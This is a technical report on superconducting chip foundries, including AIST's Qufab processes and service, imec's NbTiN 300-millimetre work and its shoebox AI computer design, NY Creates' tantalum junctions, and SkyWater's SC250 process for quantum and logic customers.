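HSTP is a version of STP2 with four times the critical current density, which should make its junctions switch about twice as fast. ADP2 has one more niobium layer than Lincoln Laboratory's SFQ5ee, though AIST planarizes only the lower seven. ADP2's power lines are at the bottom, with the lines that carry pulses between distant gates above them and the junctions near the top.

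AIST has since developed PHSTP, a fully planarized version of HSTP, and modified it for chips that sit beside qubits. Yamae, Hironaka and colleagues (2025) describe one variant, 1KP, in *Rapid single-flux-quantum and adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron cell libraries*. Its critical current density is only 1 kA/cm², so its smallest junctions have a critical current of 10 microamperes, the same as SEEQC's. Designers can reduce the currents in an SFQ circuit to a tenth of the usual value and the supply voltage from 2.5 to 0.8 millivolts, which cuts the power to 3.2 per cent of the usual level.

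AQFP circuits don't save energy in the same way. At the lower current density, their junctions need shunt resistors, and the simulated energy per switch is 8×10⁻²¹ J, about 20 times the estimate for an earlier design without shunts.

The 1KP process is still immature. On an early wafer, the critical current density was about 25 per cent above its target, and 13 of 17 types of SFQ logic cell worked in a low-speed test at 4.2 kelvin. Yamae and colleagues attribute one failure to design mistakes and the other three to thermal noise, which matters less at the much lower temperatures where qubits operate.

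### Control, defects and output

AIST has published much more about the quality of its line than SIMIT has. Critical current density is the hardest setting to control. AIST's engineers hold the wafer at 20 °C during oxidation and adjust the gas pressure according to the latest measurements, which kept the critical current density of ADP2 within 10 per cent of its target for 18 months. Resistance was less steady, and instrument problems put it as much as 25 per cent off target for part of that time.

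The critical current density varied by at most 5 per cent across a 3-inch wafer. In the line's best results, the critical currents of junctions larger than one square micrometre had a standard deviation below 2 per cent. Hidaka and Nagasawa treat 2 per cent as the limit for large circuits, which by their measurements rules out junctions smaller than about half a square micrometre.

They put the defect rate at about one per 100,000 junctions, roughly ten times the rate that Golden and colleagues found at Lincoln Laboratory. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without one is:

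25,477 junctions: e^(−0.25) ≈ 78%

100,000 junctions: e^(−1) ≈ 37%

810,000 junctions: e^(−8.1) ≈ 0.03%

The line can therefore make processors with tens of thousands of junctions, but it would almost never produce a defect-free copy of Lincoln Laboratory's largest shift register. This estimate is rough because it rests on only four defects among 413,940 junctions, in a test that AIST's engineers first published in 2014.

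Some of the defects came from tiny particles under the junctions, which raised the junctions' critical currents. AIST reduced the number of particles by growing its insulator from a gas instead of sputtering it, and many more of its test circuits worked as a result.

In 2021 the line supplied several thousand digital chips a year to collaborators. If the chips were 5 millimetres square, about 150 would fit on a 3-inch wafer, so a year's supply was probably a few dozen wafers.

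### What the tools can and cannot do

AIST prints its circuits with an i-line stepper, a machine that projects patterns in 365-nanometre light onto one part of the wafer at a time. Hidaka and Nagasawa say this machine limits how small the junctions and how narrow the wires can be. The narrowest wires are one micrometre wide, nearly three times the standard SFQ5ee minimum of 350 nanometres. The junctions come out about 0.2 micrometre smaller than drawn, but the error is consistent enough for designers to correct by drawing them larger.

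The older stepper makes circuits larger but not necessarily slower, because HSTP and ADP2 have the same critical current density as SFQ5ee. Designers at Kyushu and Nagoya universities used ADP2 for a 4-bit processor with 25,477 junctions that ran at 32 GHz. Fumihiro China and colleagues also show an 8-bit processor made with ADP2, which has 33,467 junctions and a top speed of 57.2 GHz. The 8-bit processor has more junctions than the 25,000-junction circuit that Holmes lists as the record for SFQ logic powered by direct current.

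Density is a harder limit. A basic AQFP cell in HSTP has two junctions and measures 20 by 40 micrometres, according to Yoshikawa (2025) in *Superconducting Digital Electronics*. A chip completely filled with such cells would have only 250,000 junctions per square centimetre. The largest AQFP circuit yet demonstrated, a 4-bit processor called MANA, has 21,460 junctions on a one-centimetre chip made in this process.

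The stepper's field is 22 millimetres square, so one exposure can't print a chip larger than about 4.8 cm², roughly 60 per cent of the area of the biggest AI processors. Qufab also has an electron-beam machine that can draw details as small as 20 nanometres, according to AIST's *Superconducting Quantum Circuit Prototyping Facility*, but writing large digital chips that way would be very slow.

Designers can save some space by changing how a circuit computes. A group at Yokohama National University built an SFQ arithmetic unit that represents each number as a count of 1s rather than in ordinary binary. This takes more clock cycles but uses simpler gates. The unit had about 88 per cent fewer circuit elements and ran at about 72 GHz. The group suggests using it for AI and image processing that need little numerical precision.

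Finer wiring would help too, but it can worsen flux trapping. Yokohama researchers also had AQFP shift registers made at Lincoln Laboratory, and *Characterization of Adiabatic Quantum-Flux-Parametrons in the MIT LL SFQ5ee+ Process* (2024) reports that the denser ones were significantly more likely to trap flux.

### The AQFP multiplier

Multiplication is the main operation in AI accelerators, and until recently no one had shown a complete AQFP multiplier working. Takagi, Tanaka and colleagues (2022) compared five designs in *Design of Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Quantum-Flux-Parametron Multiplier Families*. The Yokohama group then had two of these designs made at AIST, as Hoshika, Takagi and colleagues (2025) report in *Design and Demonstration of Array and Wallace-Tree Multiplier Families*.

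Both circuits multiply two 4-bit numbers. Multiplying each bit of one number by each bit of the other gives 16 partial products, which the circuit then adds. The array type adds them row by row, in a regular layout that is easy to enlarge. The Wallace-tree type combines several rows at once and finishes in fewer steps. It also had fewer junctions, took less space and used less power.

Both multipliers gave correct results for every test pattern, but the team ran them at only 100 kHz. AQFP logic should run at about 5 GHz, 50,000 times as fast. The test therefore shows that the logic and fabrication were sound, but not that the multipliers work at a useful speed.

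In 2019 Yokohama National University announced an 8-bit adder, made at CRAVITY, with 1,062 junctions. It used 1.5×10⁻¹⁸ J per operation, measured at 5 GHz, or about 1.4×10⁻²¹ J per junction. At the same rate, a multiplier with about 1,600 junctions would use roughly 2.3×10⁻¹⁸ J per operation, excluding refrigeration.

IEEE's *Superconducting Circuit Technology Developments* reports that the AQFP multipliers are at least 100,000 times more energy-efficient than multipliers in classic SFQ logic. The advantage depends heavily on clock speed, because the resistors that feed a classic SFQ circuit draw the same power however fast it runs. With a 2.5-millivolt supply, a 0.1-milliampere junction at 50 GHz uses about 3.5×10⁻¹⁸ J per clock cycle. That is about 2,500 times the adder's figure per junction, well below the reported factor of 100,000.

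Chip area is a bigger obstacle to an AI processor than energy. The cells for a 1,600-junction multiplier would cover 0.64 mm², so a one-centimetre-square chip could hold at most about 150 multipliers, with no room for memory or wiring between them.

### The foundry service

CRAVITY had supplied collaborators in Japan and abroad for years. The service that opened in October 2024 gave other groups a standard way to order chips. AIST set out the procedure that year:

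1. The user applies, and Qufab screens the application.
2. If Qufab accepts it, the user signs a contract with AIST Solutions, a company that AIST owns.
3. The user pays in advance and sends the design files.
4. Qufab makes the chips and delivers them with a data sheet.

Several users share each wafer. In the 2024 scheme, the stepper's field had room for 16 chips, each 5 millimetres square. Two were for tests and the other 14 could carry users' designs. A 4-inch wafer yielded about 14 copies of each chip.

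Under AIST's application notices, the service is open to public and private organisations from Japan and abroad, but only for research. However, AIST's leaflet *Superconducting Quantum Circuit Fabrication Facility (Qufab)* (2024) advertises a "commercial foundry", and Fumihiro China and colleagues also described the service as open to commercial use. The notices are more specific and more recent, so a company can probably order a prototype for research but not chips to sell.

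AIST took orders infrequently at first. Qufab planned to stop from January to March 2025 to replace machines, and in November 2025 AIST (2025) was still accepting applications for only the second run of that fiscal year. For fiscal 2026, which began in April, AIST (2026) planned six runs each of PHSTP and 1KP. The table gives the first four sets of deadlines. The last three sets come from AIST's notices for those runs.

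| Run | Applications due (2026) | Designs due (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 March | 27 April |
| 2 | 31 May | 30 June |
| 3 | 31 July | 31 August |
| 4 | 30 September | 29 October |

Both processes have four niobium layers. The standard service doesn't include the nine-layer ADP2, which produced the large SFQ processors, so outsiders would need a separate arrangement to use AIST's most advanced process.

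Neither the notices nor AIST's *How to use* sets conditions on nationality or mentions export controls. *How to use* covers only contacts, the logo and how to acknowledge the facility in publications. Japanese export law still applies to chips that leave the country, and AIST screens applicants and can reject them, though its published procedure gives no criteria for doing so. Even so, a foreign university has a clearer route to a chip at AIST than at Lincoln Laboratory, where access depends mainly on having a US government sponsor.

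### Who pays and what the facility is for

Users pay for their own chips, and AIST gives prices only on request. AIST buys at least some of the equipment and software they use. In October 2025 it sought bids for a process design kit for Qufab, according to JETRO's *Japanese Government Procurement*, a public list of tenders. In August 2026 it invited bids for circuit design software, with delivery due in December. Japan's public research grants also supported Hidaka and Nagasawa's work on digital circuits.

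The new investment is mainly for quantum computing. AIST's *Superconducting Quantum Circuit Fabrication Facility* describes Qufab as a shared facility for prototyping quantum computers, quantum annealing machines and qubit control circuits. Qufab now belongs to G-QuAT, a centre that AIST founded in July 2023 to help businesses use quantum technology and AI. Qufab's stated purpose does not include general-purpose digital processors, although the PHSTP process can still make them. AIST could therefore give priority to qubit work if the two competed for machine time.

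NEC worked with AIST, Tohoku University and Yokohama National University on an AQFP circuit that combines microwave signals for many qubits, so that fewer cables have to enter the refrigerator. Yoshikawa gives its power use as 81.8 picowatts per qubit. At that rate, a refrigerator that can remove 10 microwatts at the qubits' temperature could handle the circuit's heat for about 120,000 qubits, although the published measurements were made at 4.2 kelvin. NEC is a research partner in this work, and the production line still belongs to AIST.

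## imec and the move to 300-millimetre tools, 2022 to 2026

The established superconducting lines use wafers no larger than 200 millimetres, while the silicon industry makes its most advanced chips on 300-millimetre wafers. Since 2022 imec, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium, has been developing a superconducting process for 300-millimetre wafers. To do so, it replaced the metal and the barrier of the standard niobium junction. By September 2026 imec had made a circuit with three metal layers. Its best-known figures, 400 million junctions per square centimetre and an AI computer the size of a shoebox, still come from designs.

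### Why imec gave up niobium

In *Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400Mdevices/cm2*, Herr, Herr and colleagues (2023) argue that niobium has reached its limits at wire widths of about 250 nanometres. Niobium oxidizes in complicated ways, which makes narrow wires inconsistent, and later processing steps weaken the superconductivity of layers already in place. It also can't tolerate the heat required for the silicon industry's standard insulators.

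Niobium titanium nitride (NbTiN) is much more stable than niobium when heated. The titanium binds nitrogen, so the crystal has fewer gaps. Other laboratories have processed such films at up to 1,000 °C, and imec needs only 420 °C. imec's films also stay superconducting up to about 13 kelvin, compared with 9 for niobium.

The nitride's high kinetic inductance shortens the wires in storage loops. Lincoln Laboratory plans to use a similar nitride only for the inductors of SFQ7ee, but imec uses NbTiN for all its wiring. Herr and colleagues reason that when most of a wire's inductance is kinetic, its distance from the nearest ground plane matters little, and neighbouring wires interfere less. Designers can also choose between thin and thick wires whose inductance per unit length differs tenfold, so a connection can have the right inductance without taking a longer route.

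imec replaced the aluminium oxide barrier with amorphous silicon, which has no regular crystal structure. Researchers at Sperry had used silicon barriers in the early 1980s. According to Herr and colleagues, silicon allows about ten times the critical current density with a barrier four times as thick. The extra thickness reduces the junction's capacitance, so the junction switches faster. The silicon barrier also withstands higher temperatures.

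### Wires, junctions and capacitors

imec prints its patterns by 193-nanometre immersion lithography, in which ultraviolet light passes through water between the lens and the wafer to form finer details. Silicon factories use the same method for chips of the 28-nanometre generation. To make the wiring, imec deposits a film of NbTiN, etches it into wires, insulates and flattens the layer, and opens shallow holes for vias. The next film fills the holes. The industry calls this method semi-damascene.

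The wires in the 2023 tests were as narrow as 50 nanometres, and their width varied by only 1 per cent (one standard deviation) across a 300-millimetre wafer. They could not yet carry enough current for the planned power network, which needs up to 3 milliamperes through a wire 200 nanometres square:

3 mA ÷ (0.2 µm × 0.2 µm) = 75 mA/µm²

Herr and colleagues measured 8 mA/µm², although they said the wires met the design's requirements. The shortfall was gone by late 2024, when *NbTiN based two-metal level semi-damascene interconnects, Josephson junctions and capacitors* (2024) reported more than 120 mA/µm².

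The smallest junction in the 2023 design is 210 nanometres across and has a critical current of 35 microamperes. That requires a critical current density of about 1,000 µA/µm², ten times the standard SFQ5ee value. (Herr and colleagues print 100, evidently a slip, since it would give only 3.5 microamperes.) The 2024 conference abstract gives more than 800 µA/µm². imec's announcement of the same results, reproduced in Silicon Semiconductor as *Imec demonstrates core building blocks of a scalable, CMOS-fab compatible superconducting digital technology*, gives more than 2,500. Both are lower limits, so both can be true, but the difference affects how small the junctions can usefully be. A junction 150 nanometres across would have a critical current of about 14 microamperes at the lower density and 44 at the higher one, and the design assumes an average of 42.

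The junctions reported in the 2024 abstract were slower than those in the design. A junction's switching time is roughly the flux quantum divided by a characteristic voltage. That voltage was 1.8 millivolts in the design, which gives a switching time of about 1.1 picoseconds, but about 1.1 millivolts in the reported junctions, which gives 1.9 picoseconds. The reported junctions are still fast enough for the planned 30 GHz clock, which has a period of 33 picoseconds, but fewer gates can switch in sequence during each period.

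*From SFQ to Quantum Sensing* (Rouse, 2026) describes the junctions as self-shunted. In the 2023 design, a ring of slightly conducting material around each junction acts as the shunt. imec would have an advantage over Lincoln Laboratory if these junctions proved uniform enough for large circuits.

The third component, the tunable capacitor, replaces the bulky transformers that deliver power in many alternating-current circuits. In the design, a tile 5 micrometres square holds 100 junctions and 100 capacitors, which share an inductor and resonate at 30 GHz like the tuned circuit in a radio. A steady voltage can adjust the capacitance by up to 10 per cent to correct for differences across the chip.

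The capacitors use hafnium zirconium oxide as their insulator. The 2024 devices had a capacitance of about 28 femtofarads per square micrometre. Each junction needs 2.6 femtofarads on average, so its capacitor would take up about 0.09 square micrometres, which fits easily in the tile. Herr and colleagues estimate that the network would deliver 65 per cent of its power to the junctions in a typical circuit and 90 per cent if every junction switched in every cycle. They had not yet measured the capacitors' losses at low temperature when they made this estimate. According to Rouse's timeline, the capacitors later met their high-frequency specification.

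imec also tested how NbTiN traps magnetic flux. Researchers at Cornell University cooled a ground plane 180 micrometres square, with holes half a micrometre wide every 20 micrometres. Over 15 cooldowns, every vortex that stayed in the film settled in a hole. The holes cover less than 1 per cent of the area. But this was a single sheet of metal in a weak field, so it did not test the stacked ground planes that caused failures at Lincoln Laboratory. Pokhrel, Huet and colleagues (2025), in *Advancements in NbTiN based circuits for Superconducting Digital Logic*, list flux-trapping structures among the parts imec has since made and measured.

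### From 400 million junctions to 3.8 million

The target of 400 million junctions per square centimetre follows from the size of the tile. With 100 junctions in 25 µm², each junction has 0.25 µm²:

1 cm² ÷ 0.25 µm² = 400 million

This assumes that such tiles cover the whole chip. The wiring and power supply would have to fit in the layers above and below, so the design has 16 metal layers. imec had made two metal layers when Herr and colleagues published the design.

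In December 2024 imec announced that all three components worked and met their specifications. Anna Herr, scientific director of imec's Florida branch, said in the announcement that the technology was "scalable to high device densities, already exceeding superconducting state-of-the-art with 500x". imec had not demonstrated a circuit close to that density. The 500x figure probably comes from dividing the 400 million target by about 800,000, the number of junctions in Lincoln Laboratory's large shift register of 2017. Earlier circuits had fewer than 1 million junctions per square centimetre, according to the 2023 paper.

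That baseline was out of date, because Lincoln Laboratory had demonstrated about 15 million by 2023. imec's target was therefore only about 27 times the record when Herr made the claim.

In September 2026 imec presented a complete circuit with three metal layers at the Applied Superconductivity Conference in Pittsburgh. Its smallest junctions were 150 nanometres across, and imec had narrowed its wires to 30 nanometres. Electronics For You's *Superconducting Circuits Reach Record Density* reports that imec fabricated the circuit with 3.8 million junctions per square centimetre, but Adhimi (2026), in *Imec scales NbTiN superconducting circuits to 30nm*, and Ojanperä, in *Suprajohtava piiri voi ratkaista CMOSin teho-ongelman*, call the figure a "design density". Design density measures how closely the layout packs the junctions, whether or not they all work, and a small patch of circuit is enough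 to show it. None of the three articles gives the total number of junctions, the share that worked or the clock speed.

| Measure | 2023 design | Shown by September 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Metal layers | 16 | 3 |
| Narrowest wire (nm) | 50 | 30 |
| Smallest junction (nm) | 210 | 150 |
| Junctions per cm² | 400 million | 3.8 million |

imec has therefore beaten its own targets for small features while reaching about 1 per cent of its target for density. At 3.8 million per square centimetre, each junction has about 26 µm² of chip to itself, but a 150-nanometre junction covers less than 0.02 µm². Smaller junctions would hardly help. The circuit needs more layers, so that wiring and power no longer compete with the junctions for the same space.

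Lincoln Laboratory's densest circuit has about four times as many junctions per square centimetre as imec's, though its wires are much wider. That circuit was a shift register, so its higher density is weak evidence of which process is better for making a processor. imec holds the record for narrow wires, at 30 nanometres, which is about a tenth the width of ordinary niobium wires and a fifth the width of the narrowest in Lincoln Laboratory's experiments.

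### An AI computer the size of a shoebox

The best-known result of imec's programme is a design for a computer that has not been built. imec's *The need for sustainable hardware* (2024) describes a stack of 100 circuit boards carrying processors, fast memory and switches. Superconducting chips give off so little heat that engineers could stack processors directly on top of one another, which is very difficult with silicon. imec estimates that the computer would perform 20 exaflops (20 billion billion calculations a second) in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. It would give off 1 kilowatt of heat at low temperature and draw about 500 kilowatts from the grid, mostly for cooling.

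The shoebox doesn't include the refrigerator, which would be as big as three server racks. imec also compares the machine with the best supercomputers, but supercomputer rankings are usually based on 64-bit arithmetic, which takes far more circuitry per calculation.

imec puts the efficiency at more than 100 trillion operations per second per watt. The other figures support this only for the easiest kind of arithmetic, which uses 8-bit numbers and skips many multiplications by zero:

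16-bit: 20×10¹⁸ ÷ 500,000 W = 40 trillion per watt

8-bit, skipping zeros: 80×10¹⁸ ÷ 500,000 W = 160 trillion per watt

The result also depends on the refrigerator's efficiency. imec assumes 500 watts of electricity for every watt of heat removed, towards the favourable end of Tolpygo's range of 352 to 3,520. At 3,520 watts, the same computer would need 3.5 megawatts. imec argues that large refrigerators waste less energy. In its model, a superconducting system starts to use less electricity than a silicon one between tens and hundreds of petaflops, well below the size of the proposed machine.

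The energy budget on the cold side is tight but not obviously impossible. One kilowatt at 20 exaflops leaves 5×10⁻¹⁷ joule for each calculation. imec gives 2×10⁻²⁰ joule for one switching event, which allows about 2,500 events per calculation. At Tolpygo's ten switches per logic operation, that is about 250 logic operations, which also have to cover memory and data movement. Multiplying two BF16 numbers involves an 8-bit multiplication, which begins with 64 one-bit products before any additions.

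Scale is the bigger difficulty, because at a clock speed of 30 GHz the machine would have to complete about 670 million calculations in every cycle. imec has not published a working NbTiN processor from which to extrapolate. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* models the training and use of large language models on such hardware and finds substantial gains, mainly because superconducting wires relieve memory and communication bottlenecks. The model uses some measurements of real devices but simulates the performance of the whole system.

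imec's usual comparison is with 7-nanometre silicon, which was already several generations old in 2024. It claims a hundredfold gain in power efficiency and 10 to 100 times the performance. Silicon will improve further before a superconducting system is ready, as it did while IBM was developing its Josephson computer, so the eventual advantage would probably be smaller.

Several other parts of the machine are also at an early stage. Rouse's packaging plan includes memory chips at 77 kelvin, a superconducting carrier at 4 kelvin for the processors, and a fast link between the two. imec is scheduling that work up to 2030.

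### Who runs and pays for the work

imec is a large research organisation that reported revenue of €1.2 billion in 2025. The superconducting programme is a small part of it, with just over 25 people according to Rouse. The team in Leuven makes the chips in imec's 12,000-square-metre cleanroom and studies materials and system design. A second team at NeoCity, a technology park in Osceola County, Florida, designs the circuits and masks and tests the finished chips at low temperature. Anna and Quentin Herr, who lead the scientific work from Florida, previously worked at Northrop Grumman, one of the main contractors in IARPA's C3 programme.

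In 2023, Herr and colleagues credited imec's INVEST+ programme and Osceola County with supporting the work at imec. By October 2025, Rouse was also crediting the US National Science Foundation's semiconductor programme in central Florida, the Department of Energy and the Army Research Office. American public money therefore supports a process whose only production site is in Belgium.

The Department of Energy has also backed a project between imec, Cornell, NY Creates in Albany and the department's Jefferson Lab in Virginia, which uses superconductors in its particle accelerator. According to Semiconductor Digest, it was one of 11 projects that shared $73 million, an average of about $6.6 million each. Jefferson Lab develops the materials, Cornell examines them, and imec and NY Creates turn them into a manufacturing process. Anne-Marie Valente-Feliciano, the physicist who leads the materials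 work at Jefferson Lab, expects computers based on that work to take a long time to develop.

### The roadmap and imec's partners

imec doesn't yet offer a regular service like AIST's. Rouse's roadmap runs from late 2025 to 2030 in four stages. imec will first calibrate the components with two or three metal layers, then improve them with three to five. A process for multi-project wafer runs comes in the third stage, also with three to five layers. In the last stage imec will go up to seven and try to combine the process with silicon, photonics and other semiconductors.

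Seven layers is less than half of the 16 in the 2023 design. Unless the roadmap's count excludes the power layers, imec does not plan to build the full stack before 2030, so it probably won't reach 400 million junctions per square centimetre by then.

Designers would also need software, and imec is building a tool called Starling that starts from a circuit description in Verilog, a language engineers commonly use to specify silicon chips. Starling represents each signal by a pair of wires, inserts splitters where a signal has several destinations, and balances the paths so that pulses arrive in the right clock phase. If it works well, a silicon designer could use the process without first learning superconducting logic.

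A few partners may get access before the shared runs begin. On 1 December 2026 imec announced a project with Great Sky, an American start-up founded by former researchers at NIST, the US standards institute. Great Sky designs neural networks in which analogue superconducting circuits communicate using single particles of light. The two companies will make proof-of-concept chips that combine imec's superconducting devices with commercial silicon. Imec's venture fund has also invested in Great Sky.

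In Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*, imec vice president Michael Peeters says that imec is also working with foundries, operators of very large data centres and system companies, but he does not name them. The announcement doesn't disclose what Great Sky may license, what it pays, or whether it can take the process to another factory, but imec says it wants commercial foundries to manufacture the technology. imec would then own the process but no production plant, and its influence would depend on the terms of its licences.

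### Tantalum junctions in Albany

NY Creates has developed a different junction on 300-millimetre wafers, with funding from the Air Force Research Laboratory. *Ta-based Josephson junctions using insulating ALD TaN tunnel barriers* (Bhatia, Lombardi and colleagues, 2025) describes the junction, which uses tantalum for the superconductor and tantalum nitride for the barrier. Silicon factories have worked with both materials since they introduced copper wiring in the late 1990s.

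The team fills trenches in the wafer with tantalum, polishes the surface flat and covers it with insulator. It then etches a small hole down to the tantalum, and the bottom of the hole becomes the junction. The team grows the barrier by atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film in very thin, repeatable steps and is easier to control than the oxidation of aluminium.

The barrier's thickness determines whether a junction suits SFQ logic or qubits. At 4 nanometres, the critical current density was 76 µA/µm², not far below the 100 µA/µm² of SFQ5ee. At 5 nanometres, it was 1.53 µA/µm², which would give a junction 200 nanometres square a critical current of about 60 nanoamperes, typical of a qubit. One production line could therefore make both kinds of junction by changing the barrier thickness by one nanometre, although the rest of the recipe also differs. Qubits need the surrounding oxide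 removed, while SFQ chips need it to support ten or more further layers of metal.

On average, the current falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every 0.3 nanometre of extra barrier. In aluminium oxide, 0.1 nanometre has the same effect, so the new barrier tolerates larger errors in thickness. It also seems to last, as two junctions had not changed noticeably when the team measured them again after 140 days in ordinary air.

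Bhatia and colleagues report a yield above 95 per cent, but their test was weak. They tested at most 78 junctions of each size and counted a junction as good if its resistance was not an outlier, so a wider spread of resistances also widens the range that counts as good. They describe the variation in resistance across a wafer as comparable to the 8 to 20 per cent that another group found for aluminium junctions. Part of the variation came from the leads rather than the junctions, but AIST's engineers treat 2 per cent variation in critical current as the limit for large logic circuits.

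The junctions are also unlikely to suit AI processors. Tantalum becomes superconducting at a lower temperature than niobium, and the team proposes it for control chips that work beside qubits, well below 4 kelvin. The team has published tests of single junctions but has not yet reported an SFQ circuit.

NY Creates wants to turn this work into a non-profit "Quantum Foundry". Universities, national laboratories and start-ups would receive a process design kit and share wafers to make SFQ circuits and qubits. It would be one of several quantum foundries with federal backing.

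### Could ordinary chip factories adopt the technology?

imec and NY Creates have removed the most basic obstacle, heat. imec made its wires, junctions and capacitors within the temperature range of an ordinary silicon factory. It used existing machines for lithography, etching and deposition, and it needs nothing finer than 28-nanometre-generation lithography. A factory with such a line would not have to wait for a new kind of machine.

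A factory adopting imec's process would still have to develop it further. Bhatia and colleagues warn that factories can't simply reuse silicon recipes. Polishing tantalum took significant work, and tantalum nitride, which silicon chips use as a conductor, had to become an insulator. The factory would face similar work with NbTiN and would need equipment to test chips at 4 kelvin. So far, research centres have done all the published work on 300-millimetre junctions for logic. They have shown that the components are compatible with standard tools, which is easier than showing that a commercial line can make large circuits at a useful yield.

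A commercial foundry would also need enough orders. One 300-millimetre wafer can hold more than 600 chips one centimetre square. AIST's line supplied several thousand chips in 2021, most of them probably smaller, so a handful of 300-millimetre wafers could meet similar research demand for a year. A factory would have little reason to set aside machines for such small volumes unless a customer wanted superconducting processors in large numbers or someone else paid for the line.

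## Foundries financed by demand for quantum computers, 2013 to 2026

Quantum computing now brings superconducting chip plants far more money than digital logic or AI does. Most of that money is for qubits, but some quantum companies also want SFQ control chips, which need many of the same layers and components as a digital processor. SkyWater Technology, an American merchant foundry, already serves both kinds of customer at its plant in Bloomington, Minnesota. SkyWater became a subsidiary of the quantum computer company IonQ in July 2026 (Petersen, 2026, *IonQ Acquires SkyWater Technology*).

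### D-Wave's annealing processors

SkyWater's superconducting work grew out of an arrangement with D-Wave, the Canadian maker of quantum annealers. The agreement to run a production line at SkyWater's plant dates from 23 December 2012, when Cypress Semiconductor owned the plant, according to a D-Wave filing listed on CapEdge's *QBTS Dashboard*. The parties had amended the agreement thirteen times by March 2023. SkyWater says its own work on superconducting chips began in 2013.

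An annealer searches for good solutions to problems such as scheduling. Each of its qubits is a superconducting loop in which current can flow either way, and devices called couplers make the currents in neighbouring loops tend to flow in the same direction or in opposite ones. The user's problem determines the strength of each coupler. The qubits then settle into a low-energy arrangement, which represents a solution. According to D-Wave's *Per-QPU Solver Properties and Schedules*, a current Advantage2 processor has 4,589 qubits and 41,729 couplers and works at about 20 millikelvin. D-Wave and SkyWater jointly announced that SkyWater made the Advantage2 prototype on 200-millimetre wafers (SkyWater (2025)).

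Most of the junctions in such a chip control the qubits. In slides from December 2017, D-Wave (2018) counts 128,472 junctions in the 2000Q, an earlier processor with about 2,000 qubits, or roughly 60 per qubit. The chip had 18,305 converters, which store flux quanta to set the strengths of the qubits and couplers. It also had 10,960 shift-register stages made from quantum flux parametrons, the type of cell used in AQFP logic. If each stage had the basic two junctions, the registers alone contained about 22,000 junctions, slightly more than the largest AQFP circuit from a research group. An older machine, the D-Wave One, used SFQ circuits to address its programmable devices.

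D-Wave's next processor, Advantage, had more than a million junctions, according to an Ars Technica article that D-Wave reposted (Timmer (2020), *D-Wave Releases its Next-Generation Quantum Annealing Chip*). MIT Lincoln Laboratory's largest shift register had 809,000, so D-Wave was selling time on a bigger superconducting circuit than any research foundry had demonstrated. The count doesn't show how closely D-Wave packed the junctions. Lincoln Laboratory has made a memory circuit with about 4 million junctions per square centimetre, a density at which a million would fit in a quarter of a square centimetre.

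An annealer is easier to make than a digital processor with the same number of junctions, because it repeats a small set of cells, as a shift register does, and can work with some of its qubits missing. The full layout for an annealer of the Advantage2's size has 4,800 qubits, so about 4 per cent are unavailable on the chip with 4,589, though not necessarily because of manufacturing faults. Users can fit their problems to the remaining qubits, whereas a digital processor that lost 4 per cent of its logic gates would almost certainly fail.

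Speed also matters less for D-Wave's chips. Reading a result from Advantage2 takes at least 17 microseconds, long enough for AIST's 32 GHz processor to complete more than 500,000 clock cycles. D-Wave's chips therefore show that a commercial plant can make very large niobium circuits, but not that it could make a fast processor.

Even so, a production line for quantum annealers is closer to one for digital circuits than most qubit lines are. Qubits in the Advantage2 have a critical current of 4.75 microamperes. That is about 80 times the typical value for a superconducting qubit and about half the value for the smallest junctions in SEEQC's control chips. The annealer's control circuits also need several layers of wiring.

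### What SkyWater can make for others

D-Wave owns its process, so SkyWater needs one of its own to serve other customers. The tools SkyWater lists for its plant cover every main step in an SFQ process, including depositing and oxidizing a niobium trilayer without removing the wafer from the machine. The plant can also make tungsten resistors, deposit insulators at low temperature and polish niobium and oxide flat.

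SkyWater's lithography can print details as small as 55 nanometres and join neighbouring exposures into a pattern up to six inches square. AIST's machine can't print a chip larger than about 4.8 cm². Very large patterns are probably more useful for the carriers that connect several chips than for logic, because a single defect can ruin a logic circuit. SkyWater also advertises more than ten metal layers, but that doesn't mean it has made a working circuit with ten niobium layers and junctions.

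On 8 September 2026 SkyWater launched a standard superconducting process called SC250, along with a process for optical chips (Photonics Online's *SkyWater Launches Quantum Solutions Offering To Advance Quantum Technologies* (2026)). SC250 has six niobium layers as standard, and SkyWater offers a layer of Josephson junctions with it for "customized superconducting logic", which suggests that a customer wanting logic would pay for some development work. D-Wave's process also had six layers, but SkyWater didn't say in its launch announcement whether the two are related.

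SC250 could therefore, in principle, make multilayer digital circuits. It has one more layer than SEEQC's process for control chips and two fewer than SFQ5ee. SkyWater's descriptions omit the critical current density, the smallest junction and the defect rate, so it isn't possible to estimate how large a logic circuit the process could make.

Mihir Bhaskar, who moved from IonQ to run SkyWater's quantum business, writes in *I Spent a Decade Waiting on Quantum Wafers* that customers can order SC250 now. He puts full qualification, the testing that proves a process gives consistent results, on a "long-term roadmap". Early customers will therefore help SkyWater finish the process.

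Bhaskar also explains why quantum companies might pay for a specialised foundry. They order few wafers and often want unusual materials, and most chip factories have little interest in such work. In 2025 IonQ, which uses trapped-ion qubits, waited more than six months for wafers and could have only a few designs made at a time. Bhaskar says SkyWater can start a first wafer within weeks. He is selling the service, but SkyWater's long relationship with D-Wave makes his explanation of the demand credible.

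SkyWater charges customers to develop new processes as well as to make wafers. A customer with enough money can therefore pay SkyWater to develop a process, which it can't do under Lincoln Laboratory's test agreements because they exclude research and development. Both plants have DMEA accreditation.

### SkyWater's superconducting customers

SC250's first major customer is Qolab, an American quantum computer company whose co-founder John Martinis shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics. Qolab and SkyWater signed a multi-year agreement covering wafer supply, production terms and capacity planning, according to Evertiq's *SkyWater partners with Qolab to advance superconducting technology* (2026). SkyWater is also upgrading some of its tools for quantum work.

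Qolab wants to put the cold wiring, filters and amplifiers of a quantum computer into one compact package, which it will assemble and test in Wisconsin. These parts would make good use of SC250's niobium wiring, but they don't require large digital circuits. SkyWater could therefore improve its wiring through the agreement but learn little about how to make a processor. Quantum Computing Report (2026) calls the arrangement a joint development agreement, so the production terms concern a package that Qolab is still developing.

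A contract with the start-up QuamCore, worth several million dollars, is more relevant to digital logic. In November 2025, SkyWater (2025) announced that the two companies would develop a process combining SFQ control circuits with superconducting qubits. QuamCore hopes eventually to build a computer with a million qubits, and expects that running its control chips at about 10 millikelvin will reduce cabling by a factor of up to a thousand.

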